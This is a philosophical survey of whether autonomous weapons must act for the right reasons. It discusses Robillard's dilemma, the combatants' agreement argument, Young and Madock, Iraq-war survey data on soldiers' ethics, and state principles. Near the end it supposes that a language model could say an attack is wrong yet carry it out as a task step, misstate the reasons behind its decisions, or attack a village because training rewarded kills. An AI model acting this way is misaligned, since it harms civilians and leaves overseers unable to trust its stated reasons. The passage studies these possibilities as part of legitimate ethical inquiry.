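Burri's proposal has a practical limit, because the conditions that made an attack permissible at launch must still hold when the weapon strikes. Sparrow gives the example of a warship holed below the waterline, whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat. It no longer threatens anyone, but it may look the same on radar as a working warship. He also defines autonomous weapons partly by their unpredictability. Even when one works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. The greater this uncertainty, the less confident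 a commander can be that the weapon will meet Burri's condition, so her proposal works best for the weapons that are least autonomous in Sparrow's sense.

### Robillard's dilemma

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard argues that the critics' picture of the weapon is incoherent. He criticises both Sparrow and the 2015 paper for supposing that a weapon could make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. He thinks an autonomous weapon must be one of two things, and that neither is morally problematic in the way the critics claim.

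An autonomous weapon may be a social institution in physical form. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, a blog post based on the article, compares the weapon's software to an office building full of workers who follow a set procedure. He sees no moral difference between people and circuits carrying out the procedure. If the weapon kills the wrong person, the people who designed and deployed it are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known about the danger and could have acted differently. If no rational person could have foreseen the death, it was an accident, like the unforeseeable failure of any other weapon. The weapon may still do something that none of these people intended, but Robillard says large organisations often produce such results.

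The other possibility is that the weapon is a genuine agent, able to guide itself by moral reasons. It would then be responsible for its actions in proportion to its autonomy, as the people involved are. But it would also have rights or interests, so switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight our wars could seriously wrong it. Robillard thinks it is dangerous to imagine something in between, because designers and officers could then blame the machine and stop examining their own conduct.

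His dilemma applies to the 2015 argument that whoever or whatever decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons. If the weapon is an institution, it does not decide anything in the relevant sense, and the requirement applies to the people behind it. If the weapon is a genuine agent, it can act for reasons, and the claim that machines cannot do so is false.

Robillard's account of the weapon as an institution works better for responsibility than for right intention. A commenter on his post pointed out that so many people may contribute to an attack that nobody can say in practice how responsible each of them is. The problem is worse for right intention, because those people may have had different reasons. A programmer may have wanted to improve the weapon's accuracy, an official to cut costs, and the commander to take a hill, and perhaps none of them thought about the man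 the weapon killed. If each killing needs somebody who acts for the reason that justifies it, the commander is the only likely candidate. Her reason would have to cover a type of target, such as every armed soldier on that hill, as an artillery officer's reason already does.

*What's So Bad About Killer Robots* (2016) accepts that the weapons only carry out targeting decisions made by their human programmers, but objects that they replace human agency with artificial agency. These claims are consistent if the objection is to losing the soldier who would otherwise have been there and could have held his fire. Commanders and programmers act earlier and further away, so their good reasons do not make up for that loss. But this objection would also apply to cruise missiles, which leave nobody at the target who could hold fire.

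In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) also discuss a different problem, which arises if the weapon is a genuine agent. They argue that it will be hard to program machines to make moral decisions reliably, whether or not the machines are conscious. A robot may lack empathy and other capacities that people rely on in moral decisions. If robots become intelligent enough to overcome this, it may be wrong to create them to serve us, because they may have moral standing.

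Robillard may be too quick to assume that anything with one capacity of a genuine agent has the others. A dog, for example, has interests but no moral responsibility. Semler, in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, imagines a machine that really acts from morality but has no conscious experience. If such a machine is possible, and if only conscious beings have interests, then it could meet the 2015 paper's requirement of acting for the right reasons, and sending it to war would not wrong it. The 2015 authors would answer that acting for reasons probably requires consciousness.

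### Whether the commander's intention is enough

Dombrovszki concludes that the requirement of right intention binds only politicians and military leaders, and only in the decision to go to war. This isn't quite consistent with his earlier statement in the same article that soldiers and commanders alike must have right intention during a war, though he calls that rule debatable. He also suggests that the commander's right intention may be enough. This suggestion helps his argument most, because it explains where the reasons behind a machine's attack come from.

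The Racist Soldier is a good test of this view. Suppose a commander must stop an enemy column from crossing a bridge, and the only man close enough is a soldier who hates the enemy's people. She sends him to save the town behind the bridge, and he kills only legitimate targets. If only her intention matters, the killings are not wrong, although his hatred makes him a worse man. Many people will accept that, and McMahan's treatment of the murderous pilot suggests they should accept her order. But McMahan would add that the soldier himself acts wrongly, which Dombrovszki's view rules out.

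Dombrovszki doesn't need such a strong claim. He could accept that a soldier's hatred can make a killing wrong even if his commander's intentions are good. A machine has no hatred, so the commander's reasons are the only ones behind its attack. On this weaker view, the Racist Soldier shows that a bad reason lower down the chain of command can matter, but not that whoever or whatever carries out the attack must have a good reason of its own.

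### An agreement between combatants

In 2020 Purves and Jenkins, now writing with Michael Skerker, revised their objection. They concede that the original could also favor autonomous weapons, because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers kill from evil motives, anyone who cares about killing for the wrong reasons should welcome machines in their place. They therefore wanted an objection that does not depend on soldiers' motives.

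They start from the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same permission to kill and the same liability to attack, whichever side has the just cause. They explain it by a duty to support just institutions, including those of other countries, which is also why a tourist must obey the local police. In war, this duty means that soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules. This agreement is a model of what people take on when they enlist, not something they literally sign. The paper leaves aside the harder case of conscripts.

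When a soldier gives up this right, his enemies gain a permission, and the authors argue that only a being with duties can hold a permission. Such a being must understand moral rules as moral, which requires appreciating what a life is worth to the person living it. People learn this from caring about their own projects and knowing that they will die. A machine could follow every rule of war without appreciating what a life is worth. The authors rank it below a sociopath in this respect, because a sociopath at least values his own life.

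So soldiers cannot have given a machine permission to kill them, and an officer cannot pass on the permission they gave her. The paper compares her to an accountant, who may not send a client's financial records to another firm without asking. An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon breaks the agreement and wrongs the enemy soldiers it kills, even if it kills only soldiers whom she herself could have shot.

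The paper then reinterprets the objection about the right reasons. The objection now requires that a soldier have the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not he uses it, because beings without that capacity cannot have duties. This avoids the problem about soldiers' motives, but it also means that the two soldiers in the 2015 paper are treated differently. The Racist Soldier can presumably act for moral reasons but fails to, so on the new account he has permission to kill, unless hatred has destroyed his ability to see his enemies as people of value. The Sociopathic Soldier lacks the capacity, and the paper says that an army of sadistic sociopaths would wrong its enemies, as would an army of children or trained dogs. The new argument therefore gets no support from the case of the Racist Soldier, which in 2015 was one of the main reasons for thinking that the person who deploys the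 weapon does wrong.

They also consider a dilemma much like Robillard's. If a weapon is too simple to follow the rules of war, it is just the officer's means of killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it must be a moral agent and could hold the permission after all. They accept the point about simple weapons but deny that following the rules requires moral agency. A machine could follow the rules better than soldiers do because it identifies targets more accurately and reacts faster.

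That is plausible, but it shows only that an accurate weapon need not be a moral agent. The authors also need to show that the officer who sends the weapon is no longer the attacker. They say that the weapon has an intermediate kind of agency, so the officer doesn't count as the person who targets the enemy. The main weakness of their argument is that they don't explain how a machine that cannot act for reasons has enough agency to take the officer's place. When a handler sets a dog on a man, we say that the handler attacked him, although a dog has more of a mind than any machine in their argument. Their accountant example has the same problem. The accountant may not send a client's records to another firm, because the people there would read them, but the client would have no such complaint if he put the records through accounting software.

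The paper answers Robillard in a note, saying that soldiers have a reciprocal relationship with the people who use weapons against them, but not with the people who design them. Otherwise soldiers would be allowed to kill a retired engineer who helped design an enemy aircraft thirty years ago. This is a good reason not to treat the designers as the killers. But Robillard also holds the people who deploy the weapon responsible, and enemy soldiers have given permission to the officer who deploys it.

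The terms of the agreement can also be questioned. The authors think soldiers can accept the rules of war partly because the rules spare both sides needless suffering. If machines killed fewer soldiers and recognised surrender more reliably, soldiers would have the same reason to let enemy officers use the machines. The officer would hold the permission, so the machine would not need any.

Philosophers who reject the moral equality of combatants, as McMahan does, have even less reason to accept the argument. If a soldier loses his right to life by threatening people unjustly, it is much less clear why it matters whether a person or a machine kills him. Skerker and colleagues mainly aim to explain why so many people find killing by robot grotesque, not to convert these sceptics. They think that people who believe in the equality of combatants will feel this whether or not the doctrine is true.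 But one of the three admits in a footnote to feeling no greater aversion to death by robot than to death by terrorist.

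## Replies from 2022 to 2026: real soldiers, wars without soldiers, and newer AI

Skerker and colleagues conceded in 2020 that if a machine cannot act for the right reasons, it cannot act for the wrong ones either. In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, Young (2022) bases an argument for autonomous weapons on the same point.

### Ordinary troops and ideal troops

Young compares autonomous weapons with ideal troops, who always act for the right reasons, and regular troops, who probably do but without any guarantee. If reasons for acting were all that mattered, Young would choose ideal troops over machines, and machines over regular troops. So the 2015 argument favours human soldiers only if we imagine them as better than they are. Once we also count lives, machines may be preferable even to ideal troops, because sending machines can keep people from being killed.

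The preference for machines over regular troops depends on how much worse it is to kill for a wrong reason than for no reason. Suppose the soldiers in a unit kill for the right reasons nine times in ten, and out of hatred the tenth time. Replacing them with machines, which kill for no reason, would prevent one killing out of hatred but also lose nine done for the right reasons. If we add up the gains and losses, this is an improvement only if the harm of having a wrong reason instead of none is more than nine times the benefit of having a right reason instead of none. In general, if soldiers act for the right reasons with probability *p* and for wrong ones otherwise, the ratio of that harm to that benefit must be greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 99 for soldiers who act for the right reasons 99% of the time.

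One could avoid this problem by giving right reasons no value. McMahan's rule that people must not act for a wrongful reason comes close to this, and under it a machine never does worse than a soldier. But then ideal troops would be no better than machines, and Young thinks they are better. His ranking therefore holds only if wrong reasons count for far more than right ones, or if there is a rule against taking any avoidable risk that a soldier will kill for a wrong reason. McMahan's case of the commander who is permitted to send the murderous pilot is a counterexample to such a rule.

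Young also considers the possibility that a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commander's reasons for deploying it. Young denies that this is a good reason to prefer regular or even ideal troops, though it might seem to remove the machine's advantage, since a commander can be as hateful as any soldier. That seems right, because a hateful commander can send troops too. Her reasons are still bad if she sends ideal troops, even though theirs are good, and some regular troops may share her hatred.

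### What American troops in Iraq told the Army

Evidence can partly settle how often ordinary soldiers act for the right reasons, and advocates of autonomous weapons often cite a survey from the Iraq war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, uses it to argue that armed robots need only be better than the soldiers they would replace.

The survey's results appear in the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the team worked from 28 August to 3 October 2006, and its main task was to assess the troops' mental health and the care available to them. It questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, and for the first time it asked about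 battlefield ethics. Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, published these figures for the share who agreed with each statement:

| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed if it will save the life of a comrade | 41% | 44% |
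| Torture should be allowed to gather information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| I would risk my own safety to help a noncombatant in danger | 25% | 24% |
| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |

The last figure for soldiers is uncertain. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) count 581 of the 1,320 soldiers (44%) as willing to report a comrade for this.

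The survey also asked about conduct. Warner and colleagues report that 37% of the soldiers said they had insulted or cursed noncombatants to their faces, 13% said they had damaged property unnecessarily, and 6% said they had hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily. Eleven percent said members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to accomplish a mission, and 6% said members of their unit ignored the rules.

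The Army's acting surgeon general, Major General Gale Pollock, told reporters that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. She may have been referring to torture. But according to *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007), the same briefing included the finding that 10% of soldiers and Marines admitted mistreating noncombatants or needlessly damaging property.

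These results are disturbing, but they are little help in answering Young's question, because hardly any of the statements concern killing and none is about why a soldier shot an enemy fighter. In the 2015 argument, right intention applies to exactly those killings. A soldier who thinks torture is acceptable may still shoot a gunman only to protect the patrol behind him, while a soldier who respects every civilian he meets may shoot the same gunman to avenge a friend. The second soldier would score better on the survey, although the first had the better reason for firing.

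Social psychologists have also generally found only a weak direct link between attitudes and behaviour. The questions used a five-point scale, so the 53% of soldiers who did not agree that all noncombatants deserve dignity and respect did not necessarily disagree. Nobody had validated the questions on ethics before the team used them. Local medical staff and officers picked the participants, mostly from front-line companies, so the percentages do not describe the whole army in Iraq.

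The survey is better evidence about whether soldiers obey the rules of war than about their motives. A substantial minority of front-line troops admitted to misconduct, which supports Arkin's comparison about obeying the rules. Young's comparison depends on why soldiers obeyed the rules when they did, which is much harder to find out. An anonymous questionnaire could ask them directly, but frightened soldiers may not know their own motives.

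Regular troops can also change. After a second survey in 2007 found similar levels of misconduct, an American general in Iraq ordered ethics training for everyone under his command. Officers showed their subordinates clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed what the characters should have done. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training with 421 from the same brigade about three months afterwards. The share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

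The study had no comparison group that went without the training, and some soldiers may just have learned which answers their officers wanted. Still, the training took only 60 to 90 minutes, so even a modest effect would be useful. The frequency and intensity of a soldier's combat experience predicted misconduct better than any other factor. Post-traumatic stress did not predict it once the researchers controlled for combat. This gives some support to the usual argument for machines, which is that combat does not wear them down. But the findings also mean an army can improve its soldiers' conduct by training them and limiting how long they fight, so the conduct of soldiers in one bad year in Iraq is not a fixed standard for judging machines.

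### Madock's war without soldiers

Young still gives the soldiers' reasons some weight. Madock tries to show that theories which condemn autonomous weapons for lacking reasons must be entirely wrong. He asks us to take any war and imagine that everyone in it could stay home. The two states agree in advance to fight only with autonomous weapons, in a zone without civilians. The weapons obey the rules of war and destroy only each other and government property. The loser accepts the result, as in a duel between champions. Madock excludes unjust wars and victories that would bring a tyrant to power.

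Madock argues that such a war must be permissible because nobody suffers or dies in it. But the autonomous weapons in it still cannot act for the right reasons, so the 2015 argument implies that the war is impermissible. Madock concludes that we should reject the argument.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can consistently accept Madock's war and still object to a weapon that chooses which people to kill. The first premise of their 2015 argument is about whoever or whatever decides matters of life and death. No such decisions arise in Madock's war, because nobody's life is at stake when one machine blows up another in an empty desert.

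Suppose we change the case so that their premise applies. One soldier on each side refuses to stay at home, and a machine kills both of them, while the use of machines saves ten thousand others. Most people would probably still prefer this to an ordinary war. That preference is consistent with the 2015 paper, which claims only that there is a pro tanto reason against the machines. Ten thousand lives could easily outweigh that reason, and the war could be permissible even if something about those two deaths is regrettable.

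Madock reasons this way about responsibility. In reply to Sparrow, who thinks that somebody must be responsible for each death in war, he accepts that there might be nobody to hold responsible if something went wrong in his imagined war. He considers this a small drawback compared with saving countless lives. If a lack of responsibility can be a real drawback that the benefits outweigh, so can a lack of reasons.

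He also argues that autonomous weapons cannot make the moral difference, because nobody thinks that removing them all from a war would be enough to make it permissible. But this shows only that a war can be wrong for other reasons. Removing poison gas from an unjust invasion would not make the invasion just, but poison gas is still objectionable.

His example is a stronger objection to the view that fighting with machines is wrong whatever the machines attack. It is also a reminder that the main evil of war is suffering and death, a point the 2015 authors do not deny. Madock says that his scenario is unlikely ever to happen and that he does not support deploying autonomous weapons. He wants philosophers to look harder for what is wrong with them.

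Simpson, in a short paper, also concludes that the 2015 argument is unsound as an argument of principle.

### Whether newer AI acts for reasons

These replies mostly accept that a machine has no reasons. Madock says in a note that this is strictly speaking incorrect, because autonomous weapons will have reasons for their decisions, though the reasons will be hard to discover and unlike human ones.

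A "reason" here can mean a cause, as rusted bolts might be the reason a bridge collapses, or a consideration that an agent treats as counting for or against an action. There are reasons in the first sense for what every machine does, including a landmine. According to the 2015 argument, no machine can act for reasons in the second sense. To answer it, Madock would have to show that an autonomous weapon can.

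General-purpose language models make this denial harder to defend than AlphaGo did, because AlphaGo could only play Go. A language model can discuss whether an officer may shell a house with gunmen inside and a family in the cellar. If it is told that the gunmen have left, it may change its verdict and explain why that matters. It can also use the same information to answer many other questions, such as whether the family needs an ambulance.

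Whether such a model has beliefs depends on what beliefs are. Some philosophers identify a belief by what it does: it responds to evidence, combines with other beliefs and guides behaviour. On that view, there is a much stronger case that the language model believes the gunmen have left than that a weapon believes a man is armed when its software labels him so. Desires are harder to attribute to a model, because a desire should lead to similar choices in many different situations, and a model may pursue an aim in one conversation and drop it in the next. Skerker and colleagues think that beliefs and desires probably require conscious experience. If they do, even excellent answers about the value of a life don't show that a model has either, because it could give those answers without experiencing anything.

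Semler's machine, which acts from morality without being conscious, would be a counterexample to that requirement. But the possibility of such a machine does not show that anyone has built one. A model might answer that an attack is wrong when asked, then carry out the same attack as one step in a task. It would then be able to state the reason against attacking without acting on it.

Experimenters can test whether a system acts for a particular reason without first settling what consciousness is. If a system holds fire because a man has surrendered, it should fire when he has not surrendered and nothing else has changed. It should also hold fire whether he raises his hands, waves a white cloth or shouts that he gives up, and a change in the colour of his jacket should make no difference. A system's own explanation is weaker evidence, because it may mention the surrender when something else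 in the system's instructions produced the decision. People also invent explanations for what they have done, but a model's account of its reasons is still not proof that it acted for them.

Even a system that passed these tests might only have learned to detect surrender reliably. To treat surrender as a reason, it would also have to connect surrender with other facts that matter for the same purpose, such as the fact that a badly wounded man is no longer a threat. General models have an advantage over older systems in making these connections. Systems can also make them to varying degrees, which the 2015 argument does not allow for, since it holds that machines cannot act for reasons at all.

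However, a general model's abilities are weak evidence of what the software in a typical weapon can do. A drone that recognises the outline of a tank and steers towards it needs no information about why attacking tanks can be permissible. It may work very well and still fail every test of this kind that its designers did not prepare it for. The third premise of the 2015 argument may therefore be true of most weapons even if it is false of some AI.

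The two kinds of system can also work together. An army might use a general model to read intelligence reports and choose targets, then leave the attack to a simpler program in the drone. The program that steers the drone would not respond to moral considerations, just as a soldier's trigger finger does not. If the combined system acts for reasons, it does so because of the part that chose the target.

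That would both help and hurt the case for autonomous weapons. Young prefers machines to regular troops because machines cannot act for the wrong reasons. A machine that could act for reasons could presumably act for bad ones, for example by attacking a village because its training had rewarded killing many enemies. It would then need the same scrutiny as a soldier. Madock adds that a machine that could reason morally at a human level would deserve full moral consideration, and so would be much less useful as a weapon.

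### What states ask for

Governments have mostly asked who controls autonomous weapons rather than whether the weapons have reasons. In 2019 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven guiding principles on these weapons, which Madock reads as giving priority to meaningful human control. Under the principles, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and policymakers should not describe the technology as if it were human. The principles do not mention the motives of the people in control.

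Madock finds a similar emphasis on consequences in the older law. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and requires states to review new weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, warns of harm to civilians and combatants, but goes somewhat further by saying that autonomous weapons also raise "fundamental ethical concerns for humanity".

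States could also go beyond guiding principles and adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons. A rule requiring human control would ensure that somebody could have reasons for an attack, which would meet part of the 2015 objection. A rule requiring human judgment would go further, because an officer can have the power to stop a weapon without considering whether she should. But neither rule would require right intention. An officer who hates the enemy could comply with both by studying each target carefully, approving only lawful attacks and staying ready to stop the weapon throughout.
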